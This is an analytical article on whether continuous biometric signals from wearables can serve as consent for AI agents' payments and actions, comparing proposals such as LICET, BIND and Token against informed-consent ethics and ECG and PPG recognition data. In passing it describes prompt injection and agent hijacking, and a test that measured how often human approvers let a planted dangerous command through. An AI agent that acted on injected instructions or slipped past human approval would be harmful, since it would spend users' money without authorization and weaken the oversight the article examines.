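# AI agents that treat continuous biometric signals as user consent

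## What the signals are and how they are supposed to show consent

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf. It can pay a bill, send a message or change a file, whereas a simple chatbot only writes text. Many agents ask their user before doing something expensive or hard to undo. Some designers propose replacing some of these requests with readings from the user's body. Watches, rings, glasses and brain implants can take measurements for hours at a time, and under these proposals certain measurements, such as a familiar heartbeat in a calm wearer, would count as the user's approval. Consent is a free and informed permission for a particular action, given by someone able to give it. Whether a measurement could count as consent is partly a problem of security engineering, but it also resembles a problem doctors and judges have long faced, which is that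 people can seem to agree when they have not.

### Why agents ask

In ordinary software, a user's click on a "Pay" button shows both that they approve and what they approve. An agent works from less explicit input. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, gives the example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice along with a voice command. The agent has to work out what the user wants and how far its own authority extends, and a wrong guess can move money. This is why agents use approval prompts, which let a person accept or reject the agent's decision before it acts.

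Two products from November 2026 ask for the user's approval at different points. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets the company's agents pay merchants, and *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), users review the items, see the total, choose a card and then approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This is already biometric approval, but users give it deliberately, with the purchase on the screen. The payments company Cashfree asks earlier. In its invite-only pilot, the user loads a prepaid balance and sets an amount, a number of payments and an expiry date for each task, and the assistant later pays bills within those limits. *Cashfree’s AI bill payments* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) points out that this approach is weak because a spending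 limit does not check the invoice.

### The case for replacing the prompt

The first complaint about prompts is that there are too many. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

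Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure proves little by itself. Anthropic also ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor and not told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, it swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

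Anthropic published these numbers to justify a product change, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. Even so, a safeguard that stops one dangerous command in seven is poor. But the same data complicate the case for bodily signals. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people do push back when the question is worth reading. And Anthropic's remedy was an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands by examining the command itself, which a wristband doesn't do.

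Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report a similar worry in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, from a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They argue that asking for explicit consent at every decision would probably fail, as cookie banners did, by teaching people to click through. They suggest that an agent should ask only when it departs from its expected path, but leave open where to set that threshold. For highly sensitive decisions, they suggest requiring authentication instead of a yes/no prompt, which is one way biometrics enter the discussion.

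Wagman (2026) makes a more commercial version of the complaint in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, and thinks that an agent needing approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Wagman expects users to end up approving the original instruction instead of each transaction. The proposed remedy requires no body sensor. It is a better mandate, a signed record of what the agent may do, including the trade-offs the user accepts and the cases where the agent must come back and ask.

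The second motive is to protect against stolen credentials. A thief with a password can use it from anywhere until somebody changes it. Lazzouni, in *The Role Of Biometric Identity In The Age Of Agentic AI*, an article on the website of the biometrics company Aware, argues that faces, voices and behaviour give "living proof of presence" and tie an agent's actions to a human being. Checks would run in the background without slowing anything down. Routine purchases such as groceries could rely on behavioural or device signals, and the agent would ask for an explicit biometric check only when the risk was high or the event unusual. Aware sells such systems, but the core of the argument is sound, because a leaked password does not give a thief the body that the biometric signals come from.

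NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, state that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass. Lazzouni therefore goes too far in writing that biometrics, unlike passwords, are not easily stolen. Lazzouni also suggests a voice match as one of two checks for an online purchase, but the guidelines forbid voice comparison for authentication.

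The third motive, accessibility, gets less attention and may be the best. A person with paralysis or a severe tremor who must tap and type a PIN may end up giving the phone and the PIN to a carer, which reduces their independence and security. For someone with a brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands or text, a bodily signal may be the only way to operate a computer. When such a user imagines a hand movement to select "Pay", they are performing an authorization gesture, a deliberate act that indicates approval, just as pressing a button does. With implicit approval, the system instead infers approval from a state or behaviour, such as calm, that the person did not produce in order to approve. The accessibility argument is strong for authorization gestures but does not automatically apply to implicit approval.

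When an agent starts work unasked, the user has no natural moment to approve it, which makes it tempting to infer approval from the user's condition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, describes always-present assistants that watch over a user's work, messages and health and judge for themselves when to act. Their authority comes from a standing mandate that the user can revoke. The user's inferred condition helps them judge what matters and when to step in, but it does not count as approval.

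### What the devices measure

Most smartwatches and rings record the heartbeat by PPG, shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back. The amount changes as each beat pushes blood through the vessels. Some watches can also take an ECG, an electrical recording of the heart, usually while the wearer touches the watch with the other hand. Other sensors measure movement, skin temperature and electrodermal activity, the changes in how well skin conducts electricity when a person sweats. Glasses with cameras facing the eyes can track gaze, blinking and pupil width. Implants record the electrical activity of nerve cells through electrodes in or on the brain.

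Software can use a heartbeat recording to identify the wearer, by comparing the heartbeat's shape with a stored record, or to infer that the wearer is calm, from the heart's speed and regularity. NIST's *Glossary* defines "biometrics" as the automated recognition of individuals, which covers only the first use. Proposals to infer approval from bodily signals often need the second as well. It is less reliable, because a slow pulse can accompany sleep, athletic training or some heart medicines as well as calm. Ferreira, who wants assistants to infer the user's condition, concedes that they can only estimate it.

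### Recognising a person and permitting an action

Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization establishes whether an action is allowed. A bank clerk who recognises a regular customer has, loosely speaking, authenticated them, but still doesn't know whether they want to send money abroad. According to South, before a service obeys an agent, it must decide whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this time. Authentication settles only the part of that decision that concerns identity.

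A fingerprint scan on request happens once, while continuous authentication repeats the check in the background to confirm that the enrolled person (the one whose biometric record the system stores) is still using the device. The user doesn't have to do anything, which is convenient but also means the check gives little evidence that they meant anything by it. NIST treats this difference as a security matter and says an authentication process shows intent only if the person has to respond explicitly to each request. A biometric does not always meet that test. For example, a phone's front camera may catch the owner's face while they are doing something else. In such cases NIST requires an explicit mechanism, such as tapping a button. Even then, the tap shows that the person meant to identify themselves, but not necessarily that they meant to pay anybody.

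Recognition also makes errors at a measurable rate. No two readings of one body are identical, so the system accepts any reading close enough to the stored record, and its designers choose how close. The false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. NIST calls these the false match and false non-match rates. It requires at most one false match in 10,000 attempts and recommends fewer than 5 false non-matches in 100.

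Suppose a wristband performs exactly at those two limits and checks its wearer once a minute for sixteen hours, or 960 times. If 10,000 strangers each tried it on for a single check, it would accept one of them on average. It would also refuse its rightful owner 48 times a day. Wearers would not tolerate that many refusals, so a designer has to loosen the threshold, which lets in more strangers, or pool several readings before deciding. NIST's limit on false matches covers only impostors who present their own biometrics, and the guidelines warn that the rate does not account for active impersonation.

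### What consent requires

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what valid consent requires. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) lists five elements on which the literature largely agrees: the patient is told the relevant information, understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents, in the narrow sense of a final act or decision. Later lists vary a little. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* has seven elements, adding the doctor's recommendation and separating deciding on a plan from authorizing it.

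Faden and Beauchamp accept that the five elements describe medical practice but reject them as a definition of informed consent. A physician who undergoes an operation may already understand it well, so the lack of disclosure does not weaken their consent. Their own definition has four conditions: the person must substantially understand what they are authorizing, be substantially free of control by others, act intentionally, and authorize someone to do a particular thing.

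The last condition, authorization, is the most demanding. A patient may submit to a treatment because the doctor has ordered it. Faden and Beauchamp call this assent and hold that the patient has not authorized the treatment. A person who authorizes something takes responsibility for what follows and transfers to someone else their own authority to carry it out, and they must understand that they are doing so. An authorization can let another person act within general guidelines, or it can cover one carefully described procedure. Passive acquiescence does not amount to either kind, and it is roughly what an agent would be looking for in a calm pulse.

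Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish this moral sense of consent from an institutional one, in which consent is effective when it satisfies the rules in force. In their example, Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old, decides to give a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation in the moral sense, but her consent is ineffective. When a hospital patient signs a consent form without understanding any of it, the consent is effective but the patient has not authorized the procedure. A payment network could make a rule that a wristband reading is a valid approval. The reading would then be effective under the network's rules, but the rule would not settle whether the wearer had authorized the payment.

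### The argument in six premises

Put together, the inference from a bodily signal to consent runs as follows.

1. Identity: the signal is the enrolled person's.
2. Genuineness: the sensor measured it live, from a body, and it is no copy or recording.
3. Presence: the person is there and attending.
4. Intention: they mean an action to happen.
5. Knowledge: they know which action.
6. Voluntariness: they are free and able to decide.

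Therefore they consent to the action.

Identity, genuineness and presence have no counterpart on the medical list, because a doctor can usually see the patient. Knowledge replaces disclosure and understanding, without specifying how the person came to know. Voluntariness here includes competence. The premise about intention has to establish the most, because it must also supply the authorizing act. A person can want a bill paid, and know which bill, without having told anyone to pay it. The argument therefore works only if "they mean an action to happen" includes meaning to bring it about by giving the go-ahead.

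Suppose an agent pays bills for someone who wears a biometric wristband. It receives an invoice for 4,800 pounds, apparently from a supplier it has paid before, but with new bank details. The supplier may have changed banks, but fraudsters also commonly pose as suppliers and give new bank details to collect the payment. The agent checks the wristband's readings, which indicate that the wearer is calm.

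This reading makes it less likely that a thief with a stolen password is behind the request, and if somebody were threatening the wearer, their pulse might well show it. The wearer did engage the agent to pay bills, and if it interrupted them over every invoice, they would soon learn to tap "yes" without looking. But the reading contains nothing about the new account number. The wearer may be calm because they have called the supplier and confirmed the change, or because they have never seen the invoice, and the reading would be the same either way.

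## How proposed systems turn a bodily signal into an approval

Most proposals for linking a person's body to an agent's actions differ mainly in when they check the body. Vouched, an identity-verification company, checks it once, when the user activates an agent. BIND and Verified Human Root also check once, when the user delegates authority. Token, which makes fingerprint readers, wants a check before each high-risk action, while Lazzouni recommends repeated checks in the background. LICET, a protocol published in July 2026, goes furthest by inferring approval from the state of the user's body.

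Vouched and Token sell commercial products. BIND is a research prototype that its designers tested on standard collections of face photographs. LICET, Verified Human Root and the related proposal Human Continuity are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its author updates it, and publication does not mean the IETF supports it. LICET also has a public reference implementation.

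### LICET: approval from a calm body

*LICET* (Pereira, 2026) starts from the problem that a password, passkey or digital signature works just as well when its owner is being threatened or is too ill to think. Pereira calls this the "intent gap" and worries about it most where an agent might change a patient's medication, wire money or adjust a power grid.

Suppose the bill-paying agent with the 4,800-pound invoice uses LICET. It sends the LICET server a description of the action, its own identifier, the target (the supplier's account) and the time. The server then instructs the wearable to record the user's bodily signals for at least 60 seconds, because shorter recordings don't reliably measure how much the gap between heartbeats varies.

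The server first checks the user's identity. It reduces the new ECG to a list of numbers describing the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract, and compares that list with the one from the user's enrolment. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Pereira recommends accepting a score of 0.85 or more but gives no false accept or false reject rate for that threshold. The check uses the spike's shape rather than the heart rate because Pereira expects common medicines to have little effect on the shape.

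The server then checks liveness. It subtracts the user's usual skin conductance from the current level and divides by the usual spread. The result must exceed a threshold, but Pereira does not recommend a value for it. Skin conductance has an advantage over pulse because beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and mask some signs of fear, do not stop people sweating. But few watches can measure it. The Apple Watch, the only product Pereira names as a source of ECGs, lacks the sensor. When a watch lacks the sensor, the server logs that it could not verify liveness and continues.

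The server also checks the readings for three patterns that might mean somebody has drugged the user with beta-blockers, opioids or drugs such as scopolamine. If blood oxygen is below 90 per cent, it treats the user as cognitively impaired and refuses the request.

The last check measures how far the user is from their own calm state:

$$D_M=\sqrt{(z-\mu_{calm})^{T}\,S^{-1}\,(z-\mu_{calm})}$$

Here *z* lists five signals, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from the user's average: beat-to-beat variation, skin conductance, the rate of sudden rises in skin conductance, skin temperature and fine muscle tremor. *μ* gives the same values for the user's calm state, and *S* describes how the signals vary together. Pereira recommends refusing any request when the distance exceeds 2.5. If the signals varied independently around a calm average of zero, the distance would be the square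 root of the sum of their squares. Five signals that were each one standard deviation off would then give about 2.2 and pass, but a single signal three standard deviations off would fail. The calm state comes from at least five three-minute sessions spread over three or more days, which is little data for estimating how five signals vary together.

If the readings pass, the server creates a record of the approval, beginning with what Pereira calls an intent hash:

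$$h=\text{SHA-256}(a\,\|\,id_A\,\|\,tgt\,\|\,ts)$$

The system joins the action, the agent's identifier, the target and the time end to end, then hashes the result with SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit string. Changing one character of the input gives a different string, so nobody can reuse an approval for one account number to pay another.

The server uses the hash and a secret master key to derive a key for this one event. It uses that key to compute a "biometric signature" over the hash, heart rate, blood oxygen, heart-rate variability and time. It adds a mathematical proof, meant to let an auditor confirm that the signature existed without seeing the readings. It then writes the result to a ledger that links each entry to the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Finally, it sends the agent its authorization.

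The server never shows the user the invoice or asks them for an answer in this sequence. A user who is reading a novel and has never heard of the payment can pass every check. Taking an ECG on a watch usually requires a touch, which might alert the wearer that something is happening but would not tell them what. The server can also authorize a request using data the wearable has already sent, without starting a new recording.

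Under LICET, the server should require manual confirmation only if the user's resting heart rate is more than 15 per cent away from its usual value or their skin conductance has dropped below half its usual value. Unusual payment details would not trigger it, even new bank details on a familiar supplier's invoice.

The protocol's terms "intent hash" and "biometric signature" are misleading. The intent hash covers only what the agent submitted, so if a forged invoice has fooled the agent, the hash will cover the fraudster's account number. A person makes an ordinary digital signature with a key they control, but the server makes the biometric signature by itself. That signature is therefore at most evidence that the server received certain readings when it approved the request.

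LICET does not require the user to tap "yes" to a request, though a defender could argue that any sensible deployment would. The request would appear on the user's phone first, and the readings would serve only to test whether the person who tapped "yes" was drugged or under threat. That would be a much better system and would address the gap that Pereira describes, but the user's approval would then come from the tap.

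Pereira's claims about coercion are also inconsistent. In a table comparing LICET with passwords, biometrics, passkeys and digital signatures, only LICET gets a plain "yes" under "coercion-free", "cognitively intact" and "drug-resistant". But in the text, Pereira writes that LICET "does not claim to make coercion impossible" and only makes it harder, because an attacker would have to keep five signals normal at once. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it mostly concerns attackers who use drugs, and Pereira reports no trial on people. The server also labels each request's coercion risk as low, medium or high, but the protocol has no rule for choosing the label. The "cognitively intact" claim is doubtful too, because a person with dementia can be calm and have normal blood oxygen.

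The "yes" under "liveness" also needs qualifying. Pereira warns against treating readings passed on by an ordinary phone's health software as proof of a genuine measurement. Consumer devices do not yet offer the strongest protection, in which secure hardware directly authenticates the sensor's output.

### Asking before each action

Other designers still ask a person to approve the action, a step that LICET leaves out. In the system that Token sells, an agent can prepare a payment to a supplier but cannot release the money until an authorized person puts a finger on a Token device. The system can also require a fingerprint for other actions, such as deleting records or changing who has access to a system. According to SecurityBrief US, Token's gateway intercepts each request and classes it as "allow", "gate" or "deny", so routine actions go through without a fingerprint.

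Here the user gives a fingerprint to authorize one specific transaction, which is far better evidence of approval than a calm pulse. But Token claims too much for it. Its chief executive, Kevin Surace, contrasts "probabilistic" AI monitors with "deterministic" biometric identity. A payment system can always refuse to move money without an approval, but the fingerprint match behind that approval has error rates like any other biometric. Surace also says the approval step makes it impossible for a hijacked agent to carry out an attacker's plan, but that depends on the approver noticing the plan. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86 per cent let a clearly dangerous command through.

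An honest and careful approver also needs to know that the screen is accurate. A compromised agent could display a payment of £48, collect the approval and submit a payment of £4,800. To detect this, *OASNT* (2026), another Internet-Draft, has the user's device sign a hash of the action together with a hash of the text that the device showed the user. A service that received a different action or text would find that the hashes did not match. LICET has no equivalent because it shows the user nothing.

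Several recent proposals also aim to tie an approval to an action. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes a protocol that attaches a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. Gervais (2026), in the trade article *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that biometric checks must link a deliberate approval to a specific action. According to the FIDO Alliance's website, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent requires a biometric step before an agent can complete a purchase. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Proof is developing signed authorizations.

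*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) sets rules for evidence that a human approved an agent's action. Under these rules, a log field stating that a human approved is not evidence by itself. An approval for a different action from the one in the record does not count, and the absence of an approval must never count as consent. When a record contains the approval itself, Schrock requires the approver's own signature over the action, so LICET's server-made signature would not qualify.

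### BIND: locking a task to a face

Systems that require approval for every action need the user to be available whenever the agent works. Systems that check the user only at delegation avoid this problem. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes the most fully developed of these, called BIND.

An ordinary access token shows what its holder may do, but usually not which agent may use it or for which task. When one agent passes work to another, it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for the result. To address this, BIND combines the agent's identity, the limits of its task and the user's face into a single piece of data that the agent carries.

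To begin, the agent works out what permissions the task requires and presents its identity, *a*, and this scope, *s*, to the user. The scope might be "pay supplier invoices until Friday". BIND joins the two, encrypts them and applies an error-correcting code:

$$A=\text{FEC}_{enc}\big(E([a\,\|\,s])\big)$$

Here *E* is encryption that only a token service can undo. The error-correcting code, FEC, adds redundant bits, so that a computer can recover the original even when some bits are wrong. A camera then takes a fresh picture of the user's face. Software turns the picture into a string of bits, *b̃*, and combines it with *A*:

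$$S=\tilde b\oplus A$$

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Applying the same string twice cancels it out. If the face is encoded as 1011 and the task as 0110, combining them gives 1101, and applying 1011 again gives back 0110. The agent carries *S*, the user's encrypted identity, and a hash for checking the result.

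When the agent wants to act, it presents this package to an identity provider, which already holds a record, *b*, from the user's enrolment. The provider computes

$$\text{FEC}_{dec}(b\oplus S)$$

where the decoder repairs the wrong bits. Two pictures of one face never give exactly the same string. If the enrolled face were 1010 in the example above, the result would be 0111, which has one wrong bit. A code of realistic length can repair a limited share of such errors, about 14 per cent in the best-performing versions of BIND. With a stranger's face, too many bits differ and the decoder produces nonsense. If the hash confirms the result, the provider logs the user and passes the result to the token service, which decrypts the agent's identity and scope and issues credentials for the task.

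At its best, BIND recovered 96 per cent of genuine matches with no false matches, using 1,024-bit agent tokens. On two other collections of faces, the same version recovered 93 per cent with 0.12 per cent false matches, and 89 per cent with none. Longer tokens can hold more detailed limits but lower the match rate, which fell to 85 per cent at 4,096 bits on the collection that gave the best result.

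A result of "no false matches" also depends on how many impostors the researchers tried. The false match rates for that collection are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests the researchers made about 500 comparisons. That is too few to show that BIND meets NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues leave a rigorous security analysis to future work.

BIND does not require the user to be present when the agent acts, which is its important feature for consent. The calculation uses a picture of the user's face taken at delegation and locked into *S*, and another taken at enrolment and stored in the provider's database. Benjamin and colleagues call this real-time user authentication, and the computation does run in real time, but on pictures taken earlier. The result would be the same if the user had fallen asleep or died after delegating the task.

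BIND can support a claim that a particular person gave a particular agent a particular scope. This is more than LICET can support, because the BIND user receives the agent's identity and the scope before giving a face sample. Benjamin and colleagues do not specify how to encode the scope or make it readable. The match also cannot prove that the user saw each action taken within the scope. An invoice with new bank details would fall within "pay supplier invoices until Friday" even if the user had never seen it. This is not a defect in a delegation system, since people delegate work so that they can do something else.

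BIND also brings back some of the prompts that delegation is supposed to avoid. If an agent adds other agents during a task, each must return to the user for its own face-locked package. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this only for critical tasks, but someone would then have to decide which tasks are critical.

### One live human at the head of a chain

In Zagarella's (2026) *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, the user proves once that they are live and present, and every later link in the chain of agents carries a reference to that proof. Zagarella wants auditors to be able to establish, even years later, which person is accountable for an action. Today the audit trail often ends at an account or a cryptographic key, which people can share or steal.

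Suppose a user verifies their identity with biometrics on Monday and authorizes an agent to arrange a trip. An issuer signs a record of the check that includes the time, the kind of biometrics used, a reference to the user's identity and a unique number that ties the record to this one act of delegation. The record contains no biometric data. On Thursday, the first agent delegates the hotel booking to a second agent with narrower permissions. The second agent cannot drop the reference to Monday's record without invalidating its own credentials. Before accepting the booking, the hotel's system must find the record, check its signature and unique number, and confirm that it was recent enough and that nobody has revoked it. The system must refuse the booking if any of these checks fails.

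A biometric check is "fresh enough" only if it falls within a set period of the delegation, but Zagarella sets no maximum time between the delegation and the agent's action. A fresh record on Monday can therefore support a booking on Thursday, or months later if nobody revokes it. Revocation gives the user control because it cancels the authority of every agent further down the chain, but the user has to know that something is wrong before they can use it.

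Zagarella also allows a record to require several people, each with a separate biometric check. This would help with high-stakes delegations, since an attacker could no longer succeed by deceiving or threatening just one person. The proposal does not cover how an issuer should perform the checks or what it should tell the people being checked.

Vouched sells a simpler version of the same idea. In an integration with the biometrics company Wink, it checks the user's face, palm and voice when they create or activate an agent. Vouched describes the result as a verifiable chain of human consent for later transactions, and presents it as an answer to agent hijacking and prompt injection. In prompt injection, text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. But an agent usually reads such text after activation, when the biometric check is over. The product's payment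 tokens are a more useful protection because they work only for specific merchants and amounts, which limits what a hijacked agent can spend.

### The same human, but not the same approval

*Human Continuity for HTTP* (Brezun, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how websites can tell when several accounts or agents belong to one person. For example, a person with fifty agents should not get fifty free trials from a shop that offers one per customer. Brezun works at Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity project World.

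Under the proposal, a website challenges a visitor to prove that a verified human stands behind the request. In return, the website receives a code called a continuity handle. A person's handle for a given website and purpose stays the same whichever device or agent they use. They have a different handle for another website or purpose, so websites cannot track them by comparing handles. A site can also store a list of the agents that belong to each handle, with an expiry date. Brezun leaves the method of verifying humans to later specifications and knows of no complete implementation.

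A handle therefore helps a website recognise the person behind an agent, but doesn't show whether that person wanted the agent's latest purchase. Brezun acknowledges this and defines three optional labels for sites that need more. "Subject-present" means that the verified person took part when the system generated the evidence. "Human-verified" means that a human, who may not be the verified person, responded to a prompt and completed a check. "Human-approved" is the weakest of the three, despite its name. It can rest on standing consent, such as a setting that lets software generate these proofs automatically, and requires no human interaction at the time. The human has approved sending the proof, but somebody reading a log after a disputed payment could easily think the label means that a human approved the payment.

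Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins more responsibility* describes World's AgentKit, which lets a person who has proved they are human pass that proof on to an agent. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World has also launched bank tools that combine liveness checks with agent verification. Knowing that a real human is behind an agent helps guard against large numbers of fake customers, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether that human wants to pay a particular invoice.

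### "Heartbeat" checks in the background

A single check becomes less informative over time, so the natural remedy is to repeat it. Lazzouni recommends that companies "periodically re-verify user consent" through biometric "heartbeat" checks, especially for high-risk actions. In computing, a heartbeat is a regular message confirming that a system is still running, so the check need not involve the user's pulse, and a face scan every few minutes would qualify. Ideally, Lazzouni would have these checks run passively, without the user noticing.

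Repeated scans would catch some attacks that a single check at activation would miss. If a thief took an unlocked phone from a café table while an agent was working, the next scan would detect the wrong face, or none, and the agent could stop.

The passive version is a poor test of consent, though, because it re-verifies only the user's identity and presence. Suppose the user authorizes an agent to sell some shares, reads the news an hour later and changes their mind. Their face is the same, so the next background check passes and the agent goes ahead. To re-verify consent, the system would have to give the user a chance to say no, which the user would notice. Lazzouni also describes a more visible check, a quick face or voice scan before an agent upgrades a flight or rebalances a portfolio. That comes closer to Token's gate, as long as the user can see what they are approving.

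Realeyes' *How to Verify an AI Agent Really Has Consent* is a sales pitch in which the company tells platforms to obtain explicit, granular and ongoing permission for what an agent does. But it also recommends passive identity verification at the start and a timestamped record of each permission as a way of "proving consent without constant interruptions". If the recorded permissions are explicit, they are the evidence of consent, and the passive check adds evidence of who gave them.

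### What each design offers for the six premises

The table assumes that each system works as its designers describe. "None" means that the design supplies no evidence for the premise, although a company could add some. A reading that shows someone is wearing a device, but not that they are paying attention, supports only half of the premise about presence.

| Design | Identity | Genuineness | Presence | Intention | Knowledge | Voluntariness |
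|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LICET | ECG match | Skin conductance, if the device has the sensor | Wearing the device; attention unknown | None | None | Limited: signs of calm, drug patterns, blood oxygen |
| BIND | Face match | None; assumes a fresh, live sample | At delegation only | To delegate a task | Agent and scope, if readable | None |
| Verified Human Root | Identified person | Issuer's liveness check | At delegation only | Depends on the issuer | Depends on the issuer | None, though several people may have to take part |
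| Human Continuity | Same person as before, unnamed | Left to later specifications | Only with "subject-present" | None for the agent's action | None | None |
| Activation check (Vouched and Wink) | Face, palm and voice match | Liveness detection | At activation only | To activate the agent | Merchant and amount limits, if the user sees them | None |
| Passive "heartbeat" checks | Repeated match | Passive liveness detection | At each check; attention unknown | None | None | None |
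| Fingerprint for each action (Token) | Fingerprint match | Live finger on secure hardware | At each approval | Deliberate touch | Specific action, if the approver reads it | None |

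## Identity: recognising the wearer

The wristband reading in the invoice example is evidence of the user's approval only if the user is wearing the band. Researchers have tested this premise more thoroughly than any other in the argument, because they can count how often a system recognises people. The tests in this section involve no forged signals. An "impostor" is anyone other than the enrolled person, such as a husband who puts on his wife's watch by mistake.

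### From a heartbeat to a decision

*Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system for ECGs. Software finds the main spike of each heartbeat and extracts the 0.8 seconds around it, which gives 400 numbers at 500 measurements a second. A neural network condenses these into 256 numbers, called a feature vector, which should be similar for two heartbeats from the same person and different for heartbeats from different people. The network learned this from 720,254 pairs of heartbeats. In half of the pairs, both heartbeats came from the same person.

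To check a wearer, the system compares the new vector with one from enrolment and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It accepts the wearer if the score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the owner scores 0.65 because the sensor has slipped, the system rejects them. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would let the owner in, along with any stranger who scores 0.62. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better signal or more readings.

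Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. This is useful for comparing systems, but a payment company would probably choose a stricter threshold, which would refuse the owner more often.

### A smartwatch that reads the pulse

Because an ECG on a watch usually requires the wearer to touch the watch, identity checks that run in the background mostly rely on PPG. In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a continuous PPG system on 26 volunteers with a mean age of 23. The volunteers wore a research smartwatch while resting, walking, talking and doing other everyday tasks. The watch recorded four channels of green, red and infrared light 25 times a second. Software cut the recordings into four-second windows, and a neural network estimated which of the 26 people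 each window came from.

The network identified the wearer correctly in 88.11 per cent of windows. The false reject rate was 11.77 per cent, the false accept rate 0.48 per cent and the equal error rate 2.76 per cent. The low false accept rate seems to follow from the number of volunteers. Each wrong answer counts as a false accept for one person and a correct rejection for the other 24, so dividing the 11.9 per cent of wrong answers by 25 gives 0.48 per cent. The network was also trained on all 26 people, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would accept a stranger.

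A network trained only on resting recordings reached about 41.5 per cent accuracy, against 88 per cent for one also trained on walking and typing. Accuracy was about 43.5 per cent with a single green channel, the colour most commercial wearables use.

The sampling rate mattered less. On a public collection of recordings from 22 people, accuracy stayed at 97 to 98 per cent as the researchers cut the rate from 500 measurements a second to 25, then fell by about five percentage points at 20. Lower rates also save power. The sensor drew 41.9 milliwatts at 25 measurements a second and 90 at 512. One charge lasted 25.8 hours of continuous recording, but in the live prototype a laptop did the recognising, and running the network on the watch would use more power.

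One participant then tried the system in ordinary life, after recording 20 minutes of training data a day for ten days. Over 18 waking hours that included driving, stairs and a gym session, the system was correct in 80.7 per cent of windows. This test covered only one person on one day, but it is the closest one here to how people would use a wristband.

The researchers also built a live version that returned "unknown" when its confidence fell below 0.8 and took a majority vote over five successive windows. Twenty people each enrolled and later handed the watch to two impostors for two and a half minutes each. After a two-minute warm-up, the system rejected every impostor and recognised the owners most of the time. This is a better test than the first because the network had not been trained on the impostors' data. But forty handovers without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate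 as high as 7 per cent, whereas NIST allows only one false match in 10,000.

Enrolment took 55 minutes of wearing the watch and 49 minutes of training. The trained system worked poorly on any other watch, even one of the same model, so a user who replaces a broken watch would have to enrol again.

### Accuracy falls between sessions

Many studies enrol and test people during a single recording session. The sensor stays in the same place throughout, so a network can learn its position along with the person's heart. Thiebaud and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using ECGs from 1,651 patients who took exercise tests at a Marseille hospital, 128 of whom returned for another test, typically about a year later.

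Their best system averages the scores of eight networks, each trained on a different lead (a view of the heart from one angle). Its equal error rate was 1.0 per cent within a session and 5.6 per cent between sessions. A single network that took in all eight leads did almost as well within a session, at 1.7 per cent, but its error rate rose to 16.4 per cent between sessions. The researchers attribute this rise to the network having learned how the electrodes sat relative to one another.

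A watch records only one lead. The best single lead in the hospital data had an equal error rate of 13.5 per cent between sessions. Thiebaud and colleagues got lower error rates from two public collections of ECGs taken through the fingers, which is closer to what a watch does. The rate was 3.9 per cent for 63 people recorded about three months apart, and 10.0 per cent for 78 people recorded about four years apart. Those people were at rest, and the system averaged five typical heartbeats from each session before comparing sessions, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

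Results also vary between collections of recordings. *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition* (2026) turns heartbeats into images, and its best equal error rates range from 2.43 per cent on one collection to 14.92 per cent on another. The two recordings in a comparison did not have to come from separate sessions, and the paper leaves long-term performance open.

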